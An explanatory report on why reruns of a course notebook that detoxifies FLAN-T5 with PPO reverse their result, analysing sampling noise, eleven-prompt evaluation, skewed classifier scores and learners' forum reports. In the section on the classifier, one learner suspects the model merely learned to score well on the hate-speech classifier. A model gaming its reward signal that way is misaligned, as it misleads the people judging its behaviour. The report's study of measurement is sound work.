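# Why rerunning a small reinforcement-learning fine-tune can reverse its toxicity result

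## The exercise and what happens when people rerun it

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning adjusts a language model that is already trained. The model writes text, a scoring program rates it, and an algorithm changes the model's weights slightly to make highly rated text more likely. One use is to make a model less toxic, meaning less prone to insults and hateful language. A small version fits in a notebook (a document that mixes code, its output and explanation) and runs in well under an hour.

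Many people first meet that small version in Lab 3 of *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, a course that Chris Fregly, Antje Barth and Shelbee Eigenbrode teach for DeepLearning.AI and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Coursera lists 436,084 people as enrolled. In the lab, students take a model that summarises everyday dialogues, fine-tune it to write less toxic summaries, and score it before and after. When Barth announced the course on the AWS News Blog, she presented this comparison as the way for students to get a feel for how reinforcement learning changes a model.

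Rerunning the exercise can reverse its result. In *Feedback on Lab 3*, a thread on the course forum, a learner named Ryan reported a 19.94% improvement in toxicity. Ryan then restarted the notebook and ran it all in one go, and the mean toxicity rose from 0.0249 to 0.0421, which is about 69% worse by the notebook's formula. Nothing in Ryan's account suggests that the code, data or starting model changed between the two runs.

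In this report, a run is one complete pass through the notebook (score, train, score again), and a rerun is a repeat with unchanged code. Ryan's rerun may have produced a worse model, or the two runs may have produced much the same model and only the measurement changed. Finding out which happened requires knowing what the notebook does, in places line by line.

### From dialogue to toxicity score

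*Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT to Generate Less-Toxic Summaries* (Fernando, 2023) includes the complete notebook and its printed output, so readers can inspect all the settings.

The data come from DialogSum, a public collection of short conversations with summaries. The notebook loads the 12,460 dialogues in the collection's training set, keeps those longer than 200 and no longer than 1,000 characters, and wraps each one in an instruction to summarise it. That leaves 10,022 prompts, which the code splits in their existing order, the first 8,017 for training and the remaining 2,005 for testing. The code also gives the split a seed of 42. A seed is a number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. This one has no effect because shuffling is turned off. The seed that does take effect is set later, when the notebook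 creates the trainer, the program that runs the reinforcement learning, which uses a seed of 0 by default.

FLAN-T5-base, a Google model with about 248 million weights, writes the summaries. It learned to summarise dialogues in an earlier lab of the course through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Each weight matrix adapted in the lab has 768 rows and 768 columns, or nearly 590,000 entries. The adapter adds to it the product of a 768-by-32 matrix and a 32-by-768 matrix, which together hold 49,152 weights. Adapting 72 matrices in the model's attention layers this way gives 3,538,944 trainable weights, or 1.41% of the model.

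The notebook downloads that adapter from the course's storage as a checkpoint, the weights saved at one point in training, rather than training it from scratch. The file is 14 megabytes because it contains the adapter but not FLAN-T5 itself. Everyone who runs the lab as supplied therefore starts with the same summariser. The code then makes a copy whose weights stay fixed. This copy, called the reference model, represents the summariser before detoxification.

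The rating comes from a second model, which Meta AI built on the RoBERTa language model to detect hate speech. It returns two raw numbers for each text, one for the label "not hate" and one for "hate". For a sentence in which someone tells Tommy that he didn't like the movie, Fernando's notebook prints 3.11 and −2.49. Raising *e* to each number and dividing by the sum of the two results turns them into probabilities, and the probability of "hate" is 0.0037. If the speaker calls the movie "terrible, dumb and stupid", the raw numbers become −0.69 and 0.37, and the probability of "hate" rises to 0.744.

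The lab uses this classifier's output both to train the model and to judge the result. The reward, which is the number that training tries to raise, is the raw output for "not hate", which is 3.11 for the mild sentence and −0.69 for the rude one. The toxicity score is the probability of "hate", from 0 to 1. This double use bothered slopez, who reported a decrease in toxicity of about 10% in *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?* but doubted that the model had learned anything except how to score well on Meta's classifier.

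The scoring procedure is the same before and after training. The code takes the test prompts from the top of the list, and the model writes one summary of at most 100 tokens for each (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model picks every token at random according to its own probabilities, with the usual filters for very unlikely tokens turned off. The classifier then rates the dialogue and summary joined together, rather than the summary alone.

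The code tests eleven prompts even though num_samples is set to 10, because the loop counts from zero and stops only when its counter exceeds ten. The progress bar in Fernando's output confirms the count. The split is unshuffled, so every run uses the same eleven dialogues, about half a percent of the test set. The code prints the mean of the eleven scores and their standard deviation, which measures the spread of the individual scores. Fernando's untrained model had a mean of 0.0297 and a standard deviation of 0.0336.

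Eleven is few even compared with the detoxification example in the documentation of TRL, the Hugging Face library that carries out the lab's reinforcement learning. In that example, the developers gave the models prompts labelled as toxic and measured the toxicity of 400 sampled examples.

### Ten steps of training

Between the two scorings comes the training itself. The algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization), and the notebook lets it run for ten steps. In one step, the following happens:

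1. The trainer takes 16 training dialogues.
2. The model writes a summary of each, again picking tokens at random. The code also draws the maximum length of each summary at random, between 100 and 400 tokens.
3. The classifier rates each dialogue with its summary, and its raw "not hate" output becomes the reward.
4. PPO compares the reward with what it expected. It makes the tokens of a summary that did better than expected more probable, and those of a disappointing summary less probable. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion within the step, PPO stops pushing it further in that direction.

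The expectation in the last item comes from the value head, an extra layer of 769 weights that the notebook attaches to the model and trains along with the adapter. PPO changes 3,539,713 weights in total, including the adapter's, according to the count the notebook prints, although its commentary gives the impression that only the value head changes. The learning rate, which scales the size of each change, is 0.0000141. The ten steps use 16 dialogues each, or 160 in total, about 2% of those set aside for training. They took fifteen and a half minutes in Fernando's run.

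The trainer also deducts a penalty from the reward to keep the model from drifting into bland or meaningless text that the classifier happens to rate well. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model and is zero when the two agree completely. Fernando's log shows KL values between 22.0 and 37.5 over the ten steps with no steady trend, which is oddly high for two models that start with identical weights.

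After the tenth step the code scores the trained model on the eleven prompts and prints a percentage "improvement":

improvement = (mean before − mean after) ÷ mean before

In Fernando's run the mean went from 0.0297 to 0.0434, and the notebook reported an improvement of −45.99%. A negative improvement is a worsening.

This formula makes a worsening look larger than an improvement of the same size, which matters when comparing reports. Toxicity cannot fall below zero, so an improvement can never exceed 100%, but a worsening has no limit. A drop from 0.04 to 0.02 gives +50%, while a rise from 0.02 to 0.04 gives −100%.

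The notebook ends with a second comparison, meant to be read through rather than to give a headline figure. Both models summarise the first 20 test dialogues, and a table lists the reward before and after fine-tuning. In Fernando's table, the reward rose for eight dialogues and fell for twelve. The largest rise was 0.83 and the largest fall 0.59, and the average across all twenty rose by about 0.03. Yet the eleven-prompt score from the same run, with the same two models and the same classifier, showed toxicity rising by nearly half. The commentary under the table describes a significant difference in the mean and median, but these results give that little support.

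Reading the summaries doesn't resolve the question either, because many from both models are poor. For example, the reference model summarized a conversation about buying a hat by writing that "#Person2# might consider a pig for Amanda". Ryan also complained about the quality of the summaries, and added that the dialogues contain little toxic language for the training to remove.

### What people report

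Ryan's two results are among several that learners have complained about. In a thread titled *Reinforcement learning made my lab model MORE toxic*, a learner named Chris reported a change of −63.55% and asked whether he had done something wrong. A member of the course staff replied that a few other learners had reported the same, others had got the expected output, and some had done much better on a second attempt. The staff member added, "There might be some random element here that's affecting the results." Another learner then reported a result of −56.47%.

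The thread *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification* contains five more results, and there is one in *Lab 3*, where a learner asked whether the steps in the notebook were wrong. In *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification*, someone answering a worried learner checked the results in their own copy of the notebook and found a large improvement. Fernando's notebook, a second published notebook and one more forum thread bring the number of publicly reported runs to sixteen.

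| Who reported it | Mean before | Mean after | "Improvement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification* | 0.0420 | 0.0179 | about +57% |
| Ryan, first run | not given | not given | +19.94% |
| *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification*, fourth result | 0.0355 | 0.0305 | about +14% |
| slopez | not given | not given | about +10% |
| *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification*, second result | about 0.0292 | 0.0291 | +0.38% |
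| Further forum thread, first learner | 0.0266 | 0.0289 | −8.78% |
| Further forum thread, second learner | not given | not given | −11.94% |
| *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification*, third result | 0.0315 | 0.0357 | about −13% |
| *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification*, first result | 0.0378 | 0.0430 | about −14% |
| *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification*, fifth result | not given | not given | −23.40% |
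| Fernando | 0.0297 | 0.0434 | −45.99% |
| *Lab 3* | not given | not given | −56.05% |
| Chris's thread, second learner | 0.0183 | 0.0286 | −56.47% |
| Chris | 0.0270 | 0.0441 | −63.55% |
| Ryan, second run | 0.0249 | 0.0421 | about −69% |
| Second published notebook | about 0.0324 | 0.0565 | −74.17% |

Values marked "about" are calculated from the other figures in their row, except the one from slopez, who gave only a round number. Five runs improved and eleven got worse, with results ranging from about +57% to −74%. The formula is asymmetric, so it understates how remarkable the best result is. If that run's two means had been swapped, the notebook would have printed −134%, far below anything else in the table.

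The sixteen runs in the table are too few and too self-selected to show that the lab makes models worse about two times in three. The course has hundreds of thousands of enrolments, and people post on a forum when a result looks wrong. A learner whose model became less toxic as promised has no reason to start a thread, and staff mentioned successful runs in their reply to Chris that were never made public. Even the improvements in the table were mostly reported in complaints or in replies to them. If the sixteen runs were a fair sample, the tilt towards worsening would still be weak evidence, because a tossed coin gives eleven or more tails in sixteen throws about one time in ten.

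The runs may also differ in their software. In the thread *Lab 3 walkthrough*, a learner could get the lab to work only by adding a line that installs TRL version 0.4.4. A staff member replied that the notebook already had a line to install a particular snapshot of the library. Some rows in the table may not be strict reruns.

The "before" column is more informative than the percentages because those scores are taken before any training. If the learners left the notebook alone, every score in the column comes from the same downloaded checkpoint on the same eleven dialogues, yet the scores range from 0.0183 to 0.0420. In *Potential Review Needed for Notebook Lab 3*, a learner named Pablo reported an even higher score, 0.0470, and flagged it as inconsistent with the one in the course video. If Pablo's score were the "before" value and 0.0183 the "after" value, the notebook would print a 61%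 improvement with no training.

Another sign that the starting score drives part of the result is that the three runs with the lowest "before" means all got worse, while two of the three with the highest improved. We would expect this if the "before" score is partly luck, because an unusually low score makes the next one look worse by comparison, and an unusually high score makes it look better. If so, learners who happened to start low were also more likely to see a worsening and complain, so the "before" column probably leans towards low values. Both means are known for only eleven runs, so the pattern is only suggestive.

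One learner, in *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification*, guessed that short training on a small part of the data leaves the result to chance, and that more data and more passes would give the "correct" result every time. Others blamed the low number of training steps or the lack of toxic language in the dialogues. These last two are good reasons to expect a small effect, but they don't explain a worsening of 60%. If the training hardly changed the model, the two scores measure nearly the same model, so a large gap between them has to come mostly from the scoring.

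Still, chance may not fully explain the result. After the second run, Ryan gave both models a toxic prompt and had the impression that the trained one repeated offensive words from the dialogue more often. This was an informal observation on a single prompt, with no count, and randomly sampled summaries could easily produce it. But a real worsening would look the same, and so might a fault in the notebook that pushes every run in the same direction. The learner who asked in *Lab 3* whether the steps were wrong was told that experts had devised them, and that perhaps the training was incomplete or the notebook had changed, which doesn't settle the cause.

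### Where chance enters

The downloaded checkpoint, the eleven test dialogues, and the classifier stay the same from one run to the next, and the classifier gives the same text the same score apart from rounding. The trainer shuffles all 8,017 training dialogues and uses only the first 160, but its default seed makes an unchanged rerun shuffle them the same way. The trainer sets that seed only after the notebook has created the value head and the "before" summaries, so those can still vary. Even with the same random numbers, a slightly different model can produce different outputs. Chance can enter at the following points, listed in the order the notebook reaches them.

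1. The value head starts from random weights.
2. The reference model picks the tokens of its eleven "before" summaries at random.
3. The value head's different starting weights lead to different updates in the first training step. From then on a slightly different model can turn the same random numbers into different summaries, so the rewards that PPO learns from differ as well.
4. While the model trains, dropout (a standard technique that blanks out a random part of the signals inside a network) acts on 5% of the signals entering the adapter and 10% of those entering the value head. It draws on the same sequence of random numbers as the summaries, so once two runs have written summaries of different lengths, dropout blanks out different signals in each.
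5. The hardware rounds its results, and a graphics processor may add up the same numbers in a different order on another occasion, so two runs with identical random draws can still end with slightly different weights.
6. The trained model picks the tokens of its eleven "after" summaries at random.

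## Random sampling when the model writes its summaries

FLAN-T5 writes a summary one token at a time. At each position, it computes a raw number for each of the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, then turns these numbers into probabilities as the toxicity classifier does for its two labels. The program picks one token, adds it to the summary and feeds the longer text back into the model to get probabilities for the next position. This continues until the program picks an end marker or the summary reaches the 100-token limit.

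Three settings in the notebook's scoring function control how the program chooses each token. With do_sample=True, it draws the token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.3 is drawn three times in ten on average. The other two settings can limit the draw to the most likely tokens. A top_k of 50 would keep only the 50 most likely, and a top_p of 0.9 would keep only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 0.9. The notebook turns both limits off by setting top_k to 0 and top_p to 1.0.

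Every token in the vocabulary can therefore turn up at any position. Each unlikely token has a very small probability, but there are thousands of them, and the program draws a new token at every position. Suppose the tokens that make no sense at a given position have a combined probability of 2%. In a 40-token summary, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

### How one odd token changes a summary

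An odd token does more harm than a misprint because every later token depends on it. In one test dialogue, Alice phones Li Hong to cancel a visit to Mrs. Brown because Alice's mother is ill. In Fernando's notebook, the reference model's summary starts "Alice cancels a visit to Mrs. Brown because her mother is ill". slopez posted another summary from the model before detoxification, and it starts "Alice's brought her money and she can't go to see her mother". slopez left out the dialogue, but it is almost certainly the same one, because the trained model's summary in that post mentions Mrs. Brown and the ill mother.

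The same weights and prompt produced both summaries. Both begin with "Alice", and then the random draws differ. One continues with "cancels", followed by the visit and the reason for cancelling it. The other continues with an apostrophe and "s", followed by some money that has no basis in the conversation, and the rest of the sentence is wrong too.

One unlucky sample can also change the toxicity result. In Fernando's table of twenty dialogues, the largest rise in reward comes from a couple's argument about quitting smoking. The reference model's summary begins "Hopeless honey tells 6061# she has bad rape", with a garbled speaker label and a violent word that don't belong in the conversation. That summary scores 0.56, while the trained model's, which is merely clumsy, scores 1.39. Much of the gain probably comes from the reference model's unlucky sample, and sampling that model again might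 well have removed it.

### Measuring the noise from the "before" scores

Evaluation noise is the spread of scores when one unchanged checkpoint is scored repeatedly. Ten repeats in the lab would take about four minutes, since the eleven "before" summaries took 25 seconds in Fernando's run. No learner posted repeated scores in the course threads, but the "before" scores can substitute for them, because each learner in effect contributed one repeat with fresh random draws. The table of learners' results has eleven of these scores, ranging from 0.0183 to 0.0420.

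The eleven scores have a mean of 0.0304 and a standard deviation of 0.0065, though the latter is only a rough estimate. Dropping the highest score, from *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification*, lowers it to 0.0056, while adding Pablo's 0.0470, if that was a "before" score, raises it to 0.0078. Even if all eleven are clean repeats with normally distributed noise, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.0046 to 0.0114.

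The spread of the mean also shows how much the score of a single summary varies. Imagine that the model summarised one dialogue thousands of times. The scores would scatter around an average for that dialogue, and the size of the scatter is the within-prompt standard deviation. Some dialogues have higher averages than others, but every run uses the same eleven, so those differences add nothing to the spread between runs. Only the scatter within each dialogue does. Averaging eleven independent draws divides their standard deviation by the square root of 11:

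standard deviation of the mean = within-prompt standard deviation ÷ √11

Multiplying 0.0065 by √11 gives a within-prompt standard deviation of about 0.022, or 71% of the mean score. This is a typical figure for the eleven dialogues (strictly, the square root of their average variance), and some will vary much more than others. The standard deviation that the notebook prints, 0.0336 in Fernando's "before" scoring, can't be used instead because it also includes the differences between dialogues.

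The notebook then compares the "before" and "after" scores, which are both noisy. If training changed nothing, they would be two independent scorings of the same model. Their variances would add, so the difference between them would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0065, or about 0.0092, which is 30% of the mean score. Without the highest "before" score, the within-prompt figure falls to 0.018 and the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.0079, or 27% of the mean.

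So a notebook that skipped the training would still print large changes. If the noise is normally distributed, about one run in three would show a change of more than 30% in either direction, and about one in twenty would show a change of more than 60%. Dividing by a noisy "before" score makes the worsenings look even larger.

Fernando's mean rose by 0.0137, about 1.5 times the standard deviation of 0.0092. In Ryan's second run, the mean rose by 0.0172, or 1.9 standard deviations. A gap at least as large as Ryan's, in either direction, would appear in roughly one in sixteen comparisons of a model with itself, which isn't rare on a course with hundreds of thousands of students.

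Both means are known for eleven runs. The change is below 0.0092 in five runs, between one and two times that in four, and about 2.6 times that in two, which are the best and worst results on record. If scoring noise were the only cause, we would expect seven or eight runs in the first group, three in the second, and at most one in the third. Most of the individual results are unremarkable given that noise, but together they are more spread out than it predicts. The spread would be wider if people tended to post striking results, as they do, or if the trained models really differed.

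The estimate may be too high, because the learners may have used different software versions and graphics processors. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on five computing clusters. One model's score on a 30-question mathematics test varied by up to 8 percentage points, even after they averaged over several seeds. Some of the 0.0065 could therefore come from differences between the learners' machines. One learner could find out how much by repeating the "before" scoring on one machine.

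### Repeated scoring of other models

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench test and counted how often each model complied. To see how repeatable the result was, they scored the same checkpoints five times at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature divides the raw token scores before they become probabilities, and values below 1 favour the more likely tokens. The lab leaves it at 1, so its sampling is more random than theirs.

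Fraser and colleagues concluded that a single model's five scores differed enough to affect a researcher's interpretation, depending on whether the model got "lucky" or "unlucky". They also printed two answers that one fine-tuned Llama model gave to the same request for insults about Asian students. The model criticised the user for asking in the first answer, but called the students an enemy and a threat to the nation in the second. A researcher who saw only one answer would get the wrong idea of the model.

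The spread was generally wider for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. The lab estimates noise only from the model before detoxification, so if the trained model's scores vary more, the difference between "before" and "after" is noisier than 0.0092. The effect may be slight, though, because the lab takes ten small steps, while Fraser and colleagues trained for up to five passes through 14,624 examples.

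This noise depends heavily on how many questions the test has. Hochlehnert and colleagues scored DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics tests. Its score on the 30 questions of AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points across ten seeds. On the 500 questions of MATH500, the standard deviation was 0.3 points across three seeds. The larger number of questions would by itself reduce 4.8 points to about 1.2. The rest of the difference may arise because the model gets 85% of MATH500 right, which leaves fewer questions that it answers correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, and because three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

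The same paper describes a case closely resembling the lab's. Open-RS is a set of models made by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B further with reinforcement learning, and its developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues rescored the models over ten seeds, the first Open-RS model got 28.9% on AIME'24 and the starting model got 28.7%. Most of the other models trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting model also showed no meaningful improvement, although DeepScaleR clearly improved.

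Larger tests give steadier results. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on Arabic-centric models, reports three runs of each model per benchmark, with only the seed changed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point, and the least stable benchmark, with an average standard deviation of 3.1 points, had only 100 questions. In *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), five seeds on 600 school mathematics problems gave standard deviations between 0.23 and 1.08 points in the reported configurations. Percentages of correct answers aren't directly comparable with toxicity scores, but all of these tests have more items than the lab's eleven, and most have many times more.

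A second language model used for scoring can add its own noise. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) measured the two sources separately. When a medication-review system was run ten times on each patient's record, each patient's scores had a standard deviation of 0.192 on average. The automated scorer's inconsistency was 0.041, about a fifth as much. The classifier in the lab makes no random choices, so nearly all of the lab's evaluation noise comes from the model that writes the summaries.

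### Averaging several summaries per prompt

The simplest remedy is to have the model write several summaries of each dialogue and average their scores. With K independent summaries per dialogue, the standard deviation of the mean becomes 0.0065 ÷ √K. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) defines its unsafe rate this way, averaging first over the K responses to each prompt and then over the prompts.

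The formula gives the following figures for the lab's eleven prompts. The times are based on 25 seconds for each set of eleven summaries, as in Fernando's run.

| Summaries per prompt | Standard deviation of one score | Standard deviation of the difference | Difference as a share of the mean | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0065 | 0.0092 | 30% | 25 seconds |
| 4 | 0.0033 | 0.0046 | 15% | under 2 minutes |
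| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0029 | 10% | about 4 minutes |
| 25 | 0.0013 | 0.0018 | 6% | about 10 minutes |
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 | 3% | about 42 minutes |

The noise falls with the square root of the number of summaries, so halving it takes four times as many. Generating ten per prompt removes about two-thirds of the noise, and scoring both models would take about eight minutes, roughly half as long as the training. For a true change of 10% to be twice the noise, each prompt would need nearly 40 summaries. More summaries make the score more precise for these eleven dialogues, but they don't measure how the models perform on the other 1,994 in the test set.

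RealToxicityPrompts, a toxicity benchmark from 2020, already used 25 continuations of every prompt. More recently, Hochlehnert and colleagues looked at averages of one to ten evaluation runs on AIME'24 and recommended at least ten for a test of that size.

Published figures can overstate how much averaging reduces error. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) scored language models ten times each on a safety scale from 0 to 100, then checked how far the average of fewer runs fell from the ten-run average. For the safer models, the typical gap shrank from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. But those nine runs also make up nine-tenths of the ten-run average. If runs are independent, this overlap makes the typical gap for nine runs one-ninth of the gap for one, which closely matches the reported drop. Measured against a model's average over a very large number of runs, the nine-run average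 should have a third of the error of a single run, or about 3 points.

### What greedy decoding gains and loses

The notebook could also avoid random sampling by setting `do_sample=False`, which makes the program choose the most likely token at every position (greedy decoding). Apart from occasional differences caused by hardware rounding, an unchanged checkpoint then writes the same summary for a prompt and gets the same score each time, so one summary per prompt is enough.

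A greedy score, however, measures different behaviour. Suppose one model gives an insulting word a probability of 5% at some point in a summary and another gives it 0.1%, but a neutral word is the most likely choice for both. Their greedy summaries can be identical, although the first model writes the insult fifty times as often at that point when the program samples. The lab's sampled scores pick up such unlikely words, including the one in the summary of the smoking argument. PPO also learns from sampled summaries, so training could change how often these words appear, and a greedy score could miss the change.

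The effect of sampling temperature depends on the model. Fraser and colleagues scored their checkpoints at temperatures of 0.7 and zero, the latter equivalent to greedy decoding. The Llama models were always more harmful on average at 0.7, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower temperatures made scores on mathematics tests more repeatable but noticeably lower.

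Greedy decoding doesn't remove all the luck from a comparison of two models, either. If two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny change in the weights can swap their order, and the rest of the summary may change as a result. The dialogue's score can then jump even though the model's probabilities have barely moved. Repeating the greedy scoring gives the same jump, so averaging repeats can't reduce it.

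One learner on the course forum noticed that the toxicity scores changed across runs, traced this to do_sample, and repeated the comparison with a setting that made the output consistent. The post gives that setting as True, which must be a slip for False. The improvement was still slightly negative, and the learner saw little difference between the two models' summaries, which is consistent with training that hardly changed the model. But the comparison used eleven dialogues and one fixed summary of each, so a few different words would be enough to make the result slightly negative. It also doesn't show whether the model's sampled summaries had become more toxic.

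## Eleven prompts and a skewed toxicity score

Averaging more summaries of the same eleven dialogues makes the score more precise only for those dialogues. Some dialogues get a high toxicity score whatever the model writes about them, so a different eleven would have a different mean.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool and works out how far the mean score would vary from one draw to another. For n prompts with K summaries each, the formula is:

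variance of the mean = (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance ÷ K) ÷ n

The within-prompt variance is about 0.00046, the square of the 0.022 standard deviation estimated from the learners' "before" scores. The between-prompt variance measures how much the dialogues' long-run average scores differ.

The notebook's printed standard deviation includes variation both within and between prompts. Fernando's "before" figure of 0.0336 comes from a function that divides by 11. Dividing by 10, the usual correction for a sample, gives a standard deviation of 0.0353, or a variance of 0.00124. Subtracting the within-prompt variance of 0.00046 leaves about 0.00078 between prompts, a standard deviation of 0.028. By this rough estimate, differences between dialogues account for 63% of the variance in the eleven scores.

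| Dialogues | Summaries of each | Summaries in total | Standard deviation of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 0.0106 |
| 11 | 10 | 110 | 0.0087 |
| 11 | 100 | 1,100 | 0.0084 |
| 110 | 1 | 110 | 0.0034 |
| 1,100 | 1 | 1,100 | 0.0011 |

Extra summaries of the same dialogues soon stop helping, because they reduce only the within-prompt part. By this formula, 110 summaries of eleven dialogues give about as precise an estimate for the whole pool as one summary each of 17 different dialogues.

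Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same effect on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test with many variants of each question template. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points.

Greedy decoding removes the within-prompt variance but can increase the between-prompt variance. Miller describes a true/false test in which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The between-question variance is 1/12 with ordinary sampling and 1/4 with greedy decoding, where the model always gives its likelier answer. Sampling one answer per question also gives a total variance of 1/4, so greedy decoding doesn't reduce the total variance here compared with a single sample.

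### What a rerun leaves unchanged

A rerun uses the same eleven dialogues, so differences between the dialogues can't explain why Ryan's result reversed. Those differences matter for whether the result would hold for other dialogues.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two kinds of variation prediction noise and data noise, and points out that repeated scoring on a fixed set of questions never shows data noise. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right, another gets 52, and neither changes its answers when the test is repeated. The second model would always come out ahead, but each model's number of correct answers would vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to another, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better.

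The between-prompt variance of 0.00078 overstates the problem for the lab's before-and-after comparison. A dialogue that scores high for both models raises both means, and much of its effect disappears when the notebook subtracts one from the other. The between-prompt variation that remains comes from differences in the effect of training, which may help with some dialogues and not with others. Wang compared two models trained from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks was about one-sixth of the uncertainty from randomness in the models' answers. That ratio may be higher in the lab, because a few dialogues account for much of its toxicity score.

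The formula also assumes that the prompts were chosen at random, but the notebook takes the first eleven in the file. If neighbouring dialogues are similar, these eleven represent the other 1,994 less well than a random eleven would.

### How one summary can change the mean

The toxicity score depends only on the gap between the classifier's two raw numbers, "hate" minus "not hate". Of the notebook's two sentences about a movie, the mild one has a gap of −5.60 and scores 0.004, while the rude one has a gap of 1.06 and scores 0.744.

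Converting the gap to a probability compresses differences at the low end and stretches them in the middle. Adding 1 to a gap of −5.60 raises the score by only 0.006, while adding 1 to a gap of zero raises it from 0.50 to 0.73, which is 37 times as much. Most of the lab's texts score close to zero, but occasionally one reaches the steeper part of the curve and scores many times higher. The distribution is therefore skewed, with a long tail of higher scores.

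Suppose that a rerun of Fernando's "before" scoring produced the same eleven scores, except that one summary went from 0.02 to 0.25. For that summary, the gap would have to change from −3.89 to −1.10, less than half the distance between the two sentences about the movie. The total would rise by 0.23, and the mean would rise by 0.23 ÷ 11, or 0.0209, from 0.0297 to 0.0506. The notebook would print an improvement of −70% if this change happened in the "after" scoring and +41% if it happened in the "before" scoring, even though the other ten scores were identical.

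A score of 0.25 is at the upper end of what the learners' results allow. None of them published the eleven individual scores, but the printed mean and standard deviation set limits on the highest one:

- It can't be more than the mean plus √10 times the standard deviation.
- Because no score is negative, it can't be less than the mean plus the squared standard deviation divided by the mean.

The toxicity scores for Fernando's trained model had a mean of 0.0434 and a standard deviation of 0.0658, so the highest score was between 0.14 and 0.25. That one text contributed between 30% and 53% of the total for all eleven. For the reference model, the highest score was at most 0.136.

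The best result on record has the opposite pattern. In *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification*, the mean toxicity score fell from 0.0420 to 0.0179 and the standard deviation from 0.0622 to 0.0181. The highest score before training was between 0.13 and 0.24, and that one text supplied at least 29% of the total before training, perhaps half. No score after training exceeded 0.076.

In the other runs that report both statistics, the mean and standard deviation also moved together. The standard deviation rose by 65% in Chris's run, 56% in Ryan's second run, and 31% in *Lab 3*. A single high score would raise both figures, but so would training that made every text more toxic in the same proportion. The pattern alone therefore can't distinguish bad luck from a real worsening.

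The upper limit also shows that the classifier rated all these texts as mild. Five runs have enough published figures to calculate it for both scorings: those of Fernando and Chris, Ryan's second, the one in *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification*, and the second result in *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification*. They cover 110 scored texts, none of which can have scored above 0.26, so the classifier gave each one at least a 74% probability of being "not hate". The large percentages that alarmed learners describe differences among texts that the classifier labels "not hate".

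### The dialogue's contribution to the score

The classifier rates each dialogue along with its summary, but training can change only the summary, which is usually the shorter part.

Fernando's second comparison suggests that the reward depends heavily on the dialogue. The models before and after training each wrote their own random summaries of the same twenty dialogues, and their rewards have a correlation of 0.82. A polite conversation about signing a contract scored 3.15 with one summary and 3.14 with the other. The conversation about buying a hat scored low, at 0.77 and 1.30. Part of this agreement must come from the summaries, because two summaries of a dialogue about an argument will both mention it. The rest comes from the dialogue text, which is identical in both scorings.

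Learners could measure how much the dialogue contributes to the toxicity score by giving the classifier the eleven prompts without summaries. This involves no random sampling, so doing it once would be enough.

A large contribution from the dialogues would limit the improvement that the notebook can report. Suppose the dialogues account for 0.02 of a mean score of 0.03 and the summaries for the other 0.01. The notebook would then report a 33% improvement if training removed all the toxicity from the summaries, and 17% if it removed half. The real scores don't add up this neatly, because the classifier rates the text as a whole, and a bland summary may even lower the score of a rude dialogue. Still, a fixed contribution from the dialogues makes a real change in the summaries look smaller without reducing the sampling noise.

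Scoring only the summaries would avoid this problem, but it would put the results on a different scale, so learners couldn't compare them with the course's figures or with each other's earlier results.

### What the classifier labels as hate

The rude sentence about the movie is a doubtful example of a toxic text, though the notebook uses it as one. The speaker insults a film, not a person or a group, and the sentence only reports what the speaker said. The classifier labels it hate speech, but few people would.

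This kind of false alarm matters for summaries because a summary reports what other people said. If someone in a dialogue calls a film stupid, an accurate summary may repeat the word and get a higher toxicity score. A vaguer summary that leaves out the complaint would probably get a lower score but tell the reader less.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) examined the gap between classifier scores and human judgement. They reduced toxicity by filtering the training data, filtering the model's output and steering generation. They then scored the resulting texts with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier trained on online comments, and asked people to rate their toxicity. On average, the human ratings fell along with the classifier's scores, so the detoxification had a real effect.

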